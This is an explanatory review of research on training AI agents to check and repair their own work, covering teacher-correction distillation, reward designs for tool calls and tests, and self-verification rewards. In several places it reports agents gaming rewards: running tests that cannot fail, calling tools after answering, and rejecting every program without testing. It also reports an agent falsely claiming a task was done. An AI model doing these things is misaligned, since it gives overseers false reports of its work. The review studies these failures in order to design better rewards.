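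This mismatch affects imitation in any long task. Suppose a student matches the teacher's action 98% of the time at each step. Over 50 steps, the chance that it never departs from the teacher's path is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Once it departs, it may be in a situation that the training data doesn't cover, which makes further mistakes more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, according to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026). Having the teacher demonstrate what to do in situations the student itself reaches can reduce this to linear growth.

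Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured the drift in coding agents. They converted the history of each run into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared students with their teacher turn by turn. The gap widened sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and kept growing after that, even though the students had trained on that teacher's runs. Final checks come late in a run, when the student's situation least resembles the teacher's.

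### Handing over at the first complete version

Luo and colleagues' method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), has the teacher check the student's work:

1. The student works on a task until it has a candidate solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over with the same history and the same files. An added instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
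3. The official grader tests the final result, and the researchers keep the run only if it passes.
4. The researchers delete the added instruction from the run.
5. The student trains on the run, but only the teacher's actions count.

For the date bug, the teacher would take over after the student changed 70 to 50, then test the edit and repair it, showing the student how to continue from that mistake. Runs with a correct candidate are also useful because they show the student how to confirm the work and stop.

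The added instruction is long and specific. It requires the teacher to work out the task's concrete requirements, accept only evidence produced after the last relevant change, and never take the expected answer from the code being tested. It also includes a warning that a check may fail because the check itself is wrong. Because the instruction is deleted before training, the student must learn to check without being told, as it will have to in ordinary use.

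Training adjusts the student to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(aₜ | x, hₜ) ], with the sum running from t = c to t = T − 1

Here:

- θ stands for the student's adjustable weights
- E is the average over the runs in the training set
- c is the point at which the candidate is complete, and T is the end of the run
- aₜ is the teacher's action at step t
- x is the task, and hₜ is everything that happened before step t, including the student's part
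- π_θ(aₜ | x, hₜ) is the probability that the student would take the teacher's action in that situation

A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if the probability is 0.05. Because the sum starts at c, the student has its own flawed work as context but isn't trained to reproduce it.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the student's part, using a similar method in which the teacher takes over at a random turn. Their 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training, 40.0% after training on only the teacher's part, and 31.8% after training on both parts. Leaving out the student's part made no difference for a 7-billion-parameter student, which was tested on different tasks.

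### What the training achieved

Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they used only tasks on which both SCVD and whole-trajectory distillation had produced a successful run. The two training sets therefore covered the same tasks and had the same number of examples, between 7,419 and 7,573. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

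| Student and benchmark | Before training | Whole-trajectory distillation | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 26.59 | 27.72 | 36.33 |
| 27B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.44 | 55.06 | 63.30 |
| 35B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.20 | 45.32 | 49.81 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.00 | 36.13 | 59.80 |
| 27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.53 | 64.13 | 72.73 |
| 35B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.73 | 53.47 | 70.00 |

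On Terminal-Bench, SCVD raised scores by 9.74 to 16.85 points and beat whole-trajectory distillation by 4.49 to 8.61 points. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, but for every student, the worst run after SCVD beat the best run after whole-trajectory distillation. The 27B student solved 70.79% of the tasks at least once in three tries after either method, so SCVD's advantage there came from solving the same number of tasks more consistently.

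The training tasks were all command-line tasks, so SWE-bench Verified shows how training affected the students' other skills. Whole-trajectory distillation lowered the 9B student's score there by 25.87 points, while SCVD lowered it by 2.20 and improved the two larger students' scores. The teacher scored 83.33%, so a weak teacher doesn't explain the large drop. Whole-trajectory distillation may have caused it by also replacing the student's way of starting a task, which had worked well on this benchmark, but the experiment didn't test this.

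### Where the gains arose

Final accuracy can be split into three parts:

final accuracy = initially right + wrong-to-right − right-to-wrong

"Initially right" is the share of runs with a correct candidate. "Wrong-to-right" is the share in which the agent turned a wrong candidate into a correct final solution, and "right-to-wrong" is the share in which it spoiled a correct one. The difference between the last two is the net gain after the candidate. These are the averages for the three students, with the first column calculated by subtracting the second from the third:

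| Training | Initially right | Net gain after the candidate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 19.7 points | 37.1% |
| Whole-trajectory distillation | 18.7% | 24.0 points | 42.7% |
| SCVD | 22.8% | 27.0 points | 49.8% |

Compared with no training, SCVD added about 7.2 points after the students produced a candidate solution and 5.5 points before. Wrong-to-right changes rose by 5.62 to 9.74 points, while right-to-wrong changes stayed below 2% for every student. After training, the students had fewer wrong candidates to fix and corrected more than a third of them, up from roughly a quarter.

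More surprisingly, about 4.1 points of SCVD's 7.1-point advantage over whole-trajectory distillation came from better candidates, even though the training covered only what happens after a candidate exists. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check and repair may also improve earlier decisions. A simpler possibility is that the repairs are examples of good coding by a stronger model, and the student uses the same skills to write its first version.

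### Who writes the first part

The two methods differ in more than whose candidate the teacher checks. Whole-trajectory distillation also trains the student on the teacher's first part, and SCVD gives its teacher a special instruction at the handover. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test with the 9B student. They varied only which model wrote the first part of each run, had GLM-5.2 continue from there, and trained the student only on the continuation:

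| Who wrote the first part | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the student itself | 33.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.46% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 31.83% |
| GLM-5.2, the teacher | 29.21% |

The order fits the theory, but the evidence is modest. The largest difference, 4.12 points, is fewer than four tasks out of 89, and repeated runs with the same training varied by a few points.

### Fewer turns, more writing

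On tasks that a student solved at least once under all three conditions, learning to check its work through SCVD training reduced the number of turns by 12.0% to 35.6% and the number of commands by 1.5% to 17.1%, compared with no training. For the 9B student, the average successful run went from 31 turns to 20 and from 58 commands to 48.

However, the students wrote much more in each turn and generated 2.6 to 4.1 times as many tokens overall. Longer reasoning might explain some of the improvement, but it isn't enough by itself, since whole-trajectory distillation increased the 9B student's output almost as much and raised its score by only 1.12 points.

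Total tokens, including the text the model reads, fell by between 0.3% and 22.4%, but that doesn't necessarily make the agent cheaper to run. Providers typically charge four to five times as much for output as for new input, and about a tenth of the new-input price for cached input, according to *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026). If output costs four times as much as new input, a successful run by the 9B student would cost about the same before and after SCVD with no cached input, but more than twice as much after SCVD if all its input were cached.

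### Does the student know that something is wrong?

Several other projects train agents on a repair that follows the agent's own mistake. An important difference between these projects is whether the student model is told about the mistake during training. In *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a 9B student first fails a command-line task, and the teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then repairs the work. The teacher is instructed to write a new, independent test instead of reusing the student's tests, which might share the student's mistake. Most of that instruction is removed before training, but the student still sees "Your previous attempt failed."

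The student can therefore learn to fix mistakes without learning to notice them. This training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%, and a version with recovery-focused reinforcement learning reached 34.8%. These scores come from a different version of the benchmark and a different scaffold, so they don't show which method is better.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed every warning. They studied agents that work across several desktop applications, where a mistake can stay hidden for a long time. In one run, a user asked for their usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. The agent, Kimi K3, failed to open the order history at step 3, kept building on that mistake, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished. In the failures the researchers labeled, mistakes took a median of 17 steps to become evident.

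To produce training examples, Hu and colleagues gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model failed work to continue, along with a hint about the mistake. If the model failed again, it got a more specific hint. A teacher took over only if the model never succeeded. They then deleted the hints and trained the model on 8,577 successful recoveries.

When the model was tested on its own failures, training on recovery examples raised the share of runs in which it recognized the earlier mistake from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on the same amount of text from ordinary successful runs raised it only to 23.6%. The difference is good evidence that recovery examples teach an agent to notice mistakes, beyond the effect of extra training.

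Full recovery remained rare after the training. When the model took control immediately after the mistake, the training raised the share of cases it solved in at least one of three tries from 1.2% to 4.7%. When it took control 20 or more steps later, it solved none, with or without the training.

The table compares the designs:

| Source | When the repair begins | What the student reads about the mistake | Runs kept |
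|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | At the first complete candidate, right or wrong | Nothing | Those that end correctly |
| Lauffer and colleagues | At a random turn | Nothing | Those that pass the tests and don't get stuck in loops |
| Xie and colleagues | After a failed run | That the attempt failed | Successful repairs that pass further quality checks |
| Hu and colleagues | At or after the mistake that caused the failure | Nothing | Those that end correctly |

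Other designs give the student a written account of the mistake. *RIPPLE* (2026) inserts a critique at a point where a coding agent could still recover, and the model that writes the critique sees only the run up to that point. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a loop in which a teacher scores the student's actions, explains the scores and takes over when needed. Xiaomi repeats the process as the student improves, so later examples cover the mistakes the student still makes.

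### Do demonstrations cure skipped checks?

SCVD's students already started checks almost every time, so training couldn't improve that much. The higher wrong-to-right share is evidence of better checking, better repair or both, but Luo and colleagues don't report separate detection and repair rates for the trained students.

A better test starts with an agent that often skips checks. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter coding agent on 5,061 recorded runs, giving more weight to runs with good results and useful exploration. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of runs in which the agent tested its work after a fix rose from 11.1% to 18.5%. On four other benchmarks, it rose by only 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

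The agent still skipped this test in more than four-fifths of its SWE-bench Pro runs. Part of the increase may also have come from more runs reaching the point where a test made sense, rather than from a greater tendency to check. The share of runs with formatting or context-length problems fell from 39.4% to 25.7%.

The tests themselves improved slightly. Mohsin and colleagues had the agent write tests for a fixed set of right and wrong patches. After training, its tests rejected 73% of the wrong patches, up from 70%, and accepted 72% of the right ones, up from 68%. Imitation does little to favor strong tests over weak ones, because the loss depends on how well the agent matches the recorded actions, not on whether a recorded test could have caught a mistake.

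A student trained only on successful runs also never sees an agent try to repair its work, fail and say so. Keeping failed runs might provide such examples, but if the teacher wrongly claimed to have finished, the student could learn to do the same. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, discarding unsuccessful teacher continuations made no clear difference to accuracy on question answering or simulated household tasks. That experiment didn't measure whether the students reported their failures honestly.

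## Does rewarding tool calls create a checking habit?

A bonus for tool calls makes agents call tools more often, but in experiments so far it has done little to make the calls useful. Rewards that depend on what a call achieves have worked better. Most of these experiments use tools that help an agent solve a task, such as zooming in on a picture or searching the web, rather than tools that check finished work, so applying the results to checking is an inference.

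### Four reward designs

An agent rewarded only for the outcome may almost stop using an optional tool, as the visual agents did with zooming. Researchers have tried at least four other reward designs. In the simplified formulas below, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tool calls, *u* is the number of unnecessary calls, and *q* is a score for how well the agent used its tools.

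| Design | Reward | Right answer, one needless call | Wrong answer, one needless call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bonus | *y* + 0.1*n* | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Bonus for right answers only | *y* + 0.1*y* if *n* > 0, otherwise *y* | 1.1 | 0 |
| Penalty for unnecessary calls | *y* − 0.5*u* | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two-stage curriculum | *q* in the first stage, *y* in the second | 1 in the second stage | 0 in the second stage |

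### A bonus for every call

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs. The agents could click through a program as a person would, or call a text tool that might do the same job in one step. Suitable tools existed for 230 of 309 tasks, but an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model called a tool on only 55 of the 309.

Fan and colleagues then added a bonus for calls during reinforcement learning. The advantage for each step was:

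advantage = (1/*T*) × (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation + 0.1*b*

Here *T* is the number of steps in the run, and *R* depends mostly on whether the run succeeded. The value of *b* is 1 if the step contained a call that ran without an error, could change something, and didn't repeat an earlier call. Otherwise it is 0. An agent got the bonus even if it failed the task. The part that depended on the outcome was typically about 0.07 in size, so the bonus outweighed it.

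Within 23 training steps, tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%. But on 48 tasks held out of training, the agent made no lasting gain. Nearly all its calls ran without an error, yet many achieved nothing. None of the 23 find-and-replace calls that used search patterns had the intended effect, and neither did any of the 16 file conversions. The software could report success even when the pattern matched no text.

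Putting the tools' documentation in the prompt had the same result. Calls to the suggested tools tripled, but accuracy didn't change. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agent needed to learn how to use the tools, and rewarding it for calling them didn't teach it how. They trained each version only once, so they might have missed a small gain.

The bonus also excluded calls that only read data, because an agent could otherwise earn the bonus by making harmless, pointless calls. Many checks only read data, so a developer who wanted to reward checks would need another way to exclude pointless calls.

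### A bonus for right answers only

If a model gets the tool-call bonus only when its answer is right, calls in failed runs earn no reward. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with two models that could zoom in on parts of an image. A right answer earned 1 point, or 1.1 if the model had also zoomed in.

The models answered the questions both with and without the zoom tool. A call counted as helpful if the model answered correctly after zooming in but incorrectly without the tool, and as harmful if the reverse happened.

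For Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, the bonus increased both helpful and harmful calls. The model zoomed in more often both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't. For Qwen3-VL, which already knew the tool, the bonus changed little. A bonus for tests could have a similar risk, because more tests of correct code mean more false alarms.

Even without the bonus, training mostly taught the models to avoid mistakes when using a tool they didn't need. Before training, when Qwen2.5-VL zoomed in on a question it could answer without the tool, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time. After training, this fell to 4.4%. On questions it couldn't answer without the tool, zooming in led to a right answer 13.2% of the time, up from 9.7%, but this increase could be due to chance.

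Ma and colleagues also examined questions that this model still got wrong after training. In 82 of 100 cases where it hadn't zoomed in, it should have. In 99 cases where it had zoomed in, it picked the wrong area in 52. In 37 others, the enlarged image contained the evidence it needed, but it still gave a wrong answer. A coding agent makes similar mistakes when it tests the wrong feature or misreads the result, and a bonus for making the call corrects neither mistake.

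Agents can also game this kind of bonus. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version that added a full point when the agent answered correctly and had called any tool. The agent often wrote its answer first and called the tools afterward, when they could no longer affect the answer. A coding agent could likewise decide its work is finished and then run a perfunctory test.

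### Teaching the tool before the task

Dong and colleagues got better results by training in two stages. Their agent could zoom in on an image, rotate it, flip it, or draw lines and points on it. In the first stage, the reward was:

½ × (best tool score + chosen tool score) + format score

The tool score measures how well the agent used the tool. For a rotated document, it is 1 if the page ends up upright and 0 if not. For a zoom, it depends on how well the selected area covers the right object. The penalty for missing part of the object is ten times the penalty for including the same amount of background. The "best" score comes from the best step in the run, and the "chosen" score comes from the image the agent names in its answer. The format score rewards a properly laid out reply.

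In the second stage, the reward was only the answer score plus the format score. The agent got no credit for using its tools, but it still made three to five calls per question. An agent trained on answers alone from the start made about one, and the bonus for right answers raised that only modestly.

The table shows scores out of 100 on four of the tests:

| Training | Rotated documents | Low-resolution infographics | Small details in images | Tables |
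|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 66.2 |
| Answers only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 70.6 |
| Answers, plus a bonus for right answers with a call | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 68.3 |
| Tool scores and answers together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 70.5 |
| Tool scores first, then answers | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 70.2 |

Combining the tool scores and answers in a single stage did no better than rewarding answers alone, so the order of training mattered. When the first stage included documents that were already upright, the agent learned to choose the original image without rotating it. Removing those documents raised the score on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and reduced the average number of calls from 6.98 to 4.26.

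This is the best evidence here that a habit can outlast the reward that created it, at least for the 200 training steps of the second stage. But the tools were still useful in that stage because upside-down pages are hard to read, so right answers kept reinforcing the calls. A checking habit learned this way would probably last only while checks continued to change the result.

### A penalty for unnecessary calls

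Agents can also learn to call tools in response to irrelevant cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from running Python. Every factual question carried a meaningless label that looked like a web index entry. After training, the model's search rate on grade-school math problems was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it.

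Similar labels on the math problems in training did little to make the model run Python on factual questions. During training, the model had improved at the factual questions but hardly at all at the math. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms a false association only with a tool it has learned to use well.

To discourage these calls, they changed the reward to:

reward = task score − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

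The researchers used GPT-5 Nano to judge whether each call was necessary and penalized unnecessary calls. With this penalty, the search rate on the labeled grade-school problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Each condition had only one training run, but the search rate fell to nearly zero with all three labels they tried.

The same penalty would probably discourage checks. The judge's instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it, and they list double-checking as unnecessary. An agent that fixed the date bug would therefore earn 0.5 if it tested the fix once and zero if it tested it twice, the same as for a wrong fix with no test.

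Under this rule, a test would have to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points to be worth running. In the earlier example of an ordinary bug fix, testing raised that chance by at most 9 points (a 30% chance of a mistake × 60% detected × 50% repaired). A developer who used this penalty would have to exempt useful checks.

### Learning to call a tool when unsure

In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose among four actions: answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that it can't help. They used the model's uncertainty in the reward.

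They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is lower when the model considers its own output more probable. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that is completely certain has a perplexity of 1. The reward was:

*m* = average perplexity of wrong decisions − average perplexity of right decisions

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*/0.1))

reward = format score + answer score + *c* × action score

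The action score is 3 for the right action, 2 for a near miss and 1 otherwise. The coefficient *c* is close to 1 when the model is more certain of right decisions than of wrong ones. Choosing the right action adds 2.64 points when *m* = 0.2, but only 0.36 when *m* = −0.2.

Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with an otherwise identical one in which *c* was always 1. The results are from When2Call, a benchmark of such decisions:

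| Training | Accuracy | False direct answers | Unsupported tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.36% | 17.11% | 41.47% |
| With *c* fixed at 1 | 72.46% | 24.76% | 5.73% |
| With *c* based on uncertainty | 80.83% | 5.07% | 17.83% |

Without the uncertainty coefficient, training greatly reduced unsupported calls, but the model answered directly more often when it shouldn't have. It also became nearly as confident in its wrong decisions as in its right ones. The overlap between the perplexities of right and wrong decisions rose from 34.50% to 70.21%, but only to 35.29% with the coefficient.

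A similar reward might teach a coding agent to run a test when it is unsure of its work. But each training example would need to be labeled with whether a check was the right choice, as When2Call labels the right action for each question. The scoring would also need to change, because it gives two of the three points for answering directly when a tool is needed, which is the mistake the training is meant to remove.

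### A test that cannot fail

Suppose a developer adds 0.1 to the reward for each test an agent runs. The agent attempts the date bug eight times and moves the boundary to 50 every time, so all eight fixes are wrong. In four of the attempts, it also runs a test that checks whether 1 equals 1.

The four runs with this empty test earn 0.1 and the other four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the group-relative advantage is +1 for each run with the empty test and −1 for each run without it. Training therefore encourages the empty test. If nothing limits the bonus, eleven empty tests on a wrong fix earn 1.1, more than a correct fix with no test.

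Several changes to the reward help only partly:

- Allowing one bonus per run removes the reason to repeat the empty test, but not the reason to run it once.
- Paying the bonus only for correct fixes removes the incentive in this group. But if all eight fixes are correct, the runs with the empty test earn 1.1 and the others earn 1, so the advantages are again +1 and −1.
- Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as *ExecCritic* (2026) does when it trains an agent to write tests, shrinks the advantages to +0.05 and −0.05. The agent still has a small reason to run the empty test.

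To remove the incentive altogether, the bonus has to depend on what the test can detect. The table shows which of four tests would earn it:

| Condition for the bonus | Empty test | 1994 test | Jensen's "55" test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The test also fails on the original code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The test also passes on Django's accepted fix | No | No | No | Yes |

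The last condition excludes the "55" test, which passes only if the answer is wrong. But applying this condition requires a fix already known to be correct, which developers often have for their training tasks.

The test also has to run on the final version of the code, before the agent claims to be finished. Otherwise the agent could change the code after the test, or answer first and test later, like the visual agents. Even then, an agent could run the 2020 test, see it fail, submit the wrong fix, and still get the bonus. Requiring a correct fix as well would prevent this, but it would also deny the bonus to an agent that ran a good test and honestly reported that it couldn't repair the code.

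### Rewarding what a check finds

A few experiments from 2026 reward tests or checks directly, but they train a separate agent to test or judge the work. They don't show whether an agent would start checking its own work.

*ExecCritic* divides the work between an agent that writes tests and one that repairs code. The test writer first learns only from examples whose tests fail cleanly on the unfixed code. This rules out the empty test and the 1994 test, but not the "55" test, because the tests don't also have to pass on a correct fix. Reinforcement learning then rewards the test writer according to what happens when its tests run.

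In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model called Arbiter to judge programs written for coding contests. Arbiter receives the problem and the program, and can write and run its own tests. It must decide whether the program is correct. If the program is wrong, Arbiter usually must also produce an input that makes it fail.

In an early trial, the reward depended only on the verdict. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per run to below one, while accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so a model could be right that often in training by rejecting every program without testing it.

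Deng and colleagues then made most of the reward depend on evidence. For a program that was wrong, Arbiter could earn:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Writes a script that runs and produces an input | 0.05 |
| Produces an input that the contest rules allow | 0.10 |
| Makes the program fail on that input | 0.75 |
| Identifies the type of failure | 0.05 |

With this reward, the model found a failing input for 62.67% of wrong programs, up from 40.61%. On a benchmark that also includes correct programs, 87.41% of its verdicts were accurate, up from 71.41%. An empty test would earn almost nothing, because most of the reward requires a real failure.

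But Arbiter still earns the full 1.00 for accepting a correct program without running anything, since no single input can prove that a program is right. Only 15% of the programs in the training set are correct, so accepting every program would earn an average of 0.15. A coding agent whose work is right 80% of the time would average 0.80 by accepting all of it, so this reward could again encourage guessing.

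Deng and colleagues also saw that a length penalty can reduce checking. When they applied one throughout training, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and success at finding failing inputs fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. They therefore alternated between periods with and without the penalty.

*VeriCUA* combines a reward for accurate verdicts with an incentive to avoid needless checks. Its judge can give a verdict on another agent's work from the recorded screenshots or send a second model, called the probe, to inspect the live program. The reward follows this order:

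- A correct verdict earns more if the judge didn't use the probe.
- A wrong verdict costs more if the judge didn't use the probe.
- Failing to reach a valid verdict earns the least.

Guessing is therefore worthwhile only when the judge is likely to be right. In one case, an agent had to add notes to every slide in a presentation. GPT-5.4, acting as judge without this training, instructed the probe to compare all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge instructed the probe to look for one slide without notes, which was enough to show that the agent had failed.

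Across three benchmarks, training raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's average agreement with the official graders from 69.58% to 74.08%. GPT-5.4 reached 68.72% with a few examples in its prompt, and its probe used about twice as many tokens. The judge trained only on desktop tasks, where its agreement rose by 8.27 percentage points. Agreement rose by 4.00 points on phone tasks and 1.25 on websites, so what the judge learned about when to check carried over only partly to other kinds of software.

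## Can an agent be rewarded for judging its own work accurately?

Researchers have trained language models this way on mathematics, and the models became better at judging answers without becoming worse at finding them. There is much less evidence for agents that use tools. A poorly designed reward can also teach a model to hide its shortcuts.

A bonus for running tests rewards an agent even when the tests can't fail. Rewarding a correct verdict avoids this problem. Suppose an agent must say whether its fix for the date bug is right and earns a point if the grader agrees. Running the 2020 test would help it earn that point, unlike running an empty test.

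### Two attempts at one problem

This line of work began with attempts to train models to correct themselves, because models without such training often spoil right answers when they reconsider them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini models answer each problem twice. Between attempts, the model was told to correct any error, but not whether there was one. A program compared both answers with the correct one during training, but in testing the model had to decide for itself whether to change anything.

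In one example, the model had to find a remainder after division by 7. It reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, then wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, and got the correct answer of 3.

Kumar and colleagues first trained the model to imitate corrections, using wrong answers paired with right ones. After this training, the model's second attempt was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first. When they added examples in which a right answer stays the same, the model scored 55.0% on both attempts. It corrected no wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

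Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a similar collapse. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to keep its first answer. The reward doesn't favor learning to correct mistakes, since a model can earn it in full either by correcting a mistake on the second attempt or by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

Their solution, called SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

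bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Bonus | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 |

The totals reveal a possible loophole, since a model could earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy rose on math and fell by only about a point on code:

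| Model and test | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, math, before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, math, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, code, before SCoRe | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, code, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On the math test, the change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, 14.4 of which came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On the code test, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

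The bonus seems to have had a modest effect. On math, the second attempt beat the first by 4.4 percentage points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. Removing either part therefore reduced the improvement by about ten problems out of 500.

### Rewarding the verdict

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to say whether their own answers are right, which SCoRe does not require. The models write a solution, judge it, and try again if they judge it wrong. They first learned this pattern from a few thousand examples built around their own wrong answers, then practiced it with reinforcement learning.

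In one version of the reward, every solution and every verdict earned 1 if it was correct and −1 if it wasn't. A model that solved a problem incorrectly, judged that solution wrong, then solved the problem correctly and judged the new solution right would earn −1, 1, 1 and 1. Another version rewarded only the final solution. Rewarding every step was especially good at making the intermediate solutions and verdicts more accurate, while rewarding only the final solution worked more consistently for stronger models.

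One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after it learned to judge its own answers. That learning probably accounts for only part of the gain, because the same model reached 80.2% by imitating a similar number of long solutions from a stronger model.

Ma and colleagues also noticed that models asked to verify an answer usually solved the problem again. The researchers preferred checks that test the answer in a different way from the original solution, and they built some of their examples with such checks.

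### Training on nothing but verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, removed the reward for solving problems altogether. At each step of training:

1. The model answers a set of math problems several times each.
2. A program compares the answers with the correct ones.
3. The researchers select an equal number of right and wrong answers, leaving out problems the model never solved.
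4. The model sees each problem with one of its own answers and judges whether the answer is right.
5. It earns a reward only if the verdict is correct.

Because the numbers are equal, approving everything earns only half the reward.

Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on the same problems, in which the model earns a reward for solving them. They then tested how well the models solved new problems and how well they judged another model's solutions:

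| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models that earned rewards only for judging solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. They also wrote less. The largest model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 after ordinary training. Chen and colleagues think this model had learned to recheck a step only when something was probably wrong.

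However, the larger models improved much less as judges. The smallest model judged 16 points better after training to judge than after training to solve, while the largest judged less than one point better. No larger models were tested, so the advantage might disappear in the models people use as agents.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best for the smallest and largest models, which then solved 22.7% and 40.3% of the problems. Mixing both rewards into every training step worked less well, and the largest model solved 37.2%.

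### Grading a proof and the model's opinion of it

A math answer is easy to compare with the correct one, but a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write proofs and another, the verifier, to score them. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

The model that wrote the proofs could improve them when the verifier pointed out mistakes. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made its self-assessment part of the reward:

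reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy × quality

Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the score the model gave itself and the verifier's score. Quality measures whether the problems the model described are real and justify the score it gave itself. A reply in the wrong format gets no reward.

The quality term closes a loophole that Shao and colleagues found while training the verifier. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof a low score while inventing the reasons for it. They trained another model to check the reasons, and the average quality of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

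The instructions also tell the model that the worst reply is a wrong solution presented as correct, and warn, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

### When does admitting a mistake pay?

If the model's explanation is sound, the formula gives these rewards for a proof that is either completely right or completely wrong:

| | Model claims it is right | Model says it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
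| The proof is right | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| The proof is wrong | 0 | 0.24 |

Under an ordinary outcome reward, the claim would make no difference.

Let *p* be the probability that the proof is right, given everything the model knows. Claiming that it is right earns *p* on average. Saying that it is wrong earns 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*). The claim earns more only if:

*p* > 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 0.5

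Admitting that the proof is wrong therefore increases the model's expected reward when it is more likely wrong than right. Changing the 0.24 would change how much honesty adds to the reward, but the threshold would stay at 50% because the model gains as much from recognizing good work as from recognizing bad work.

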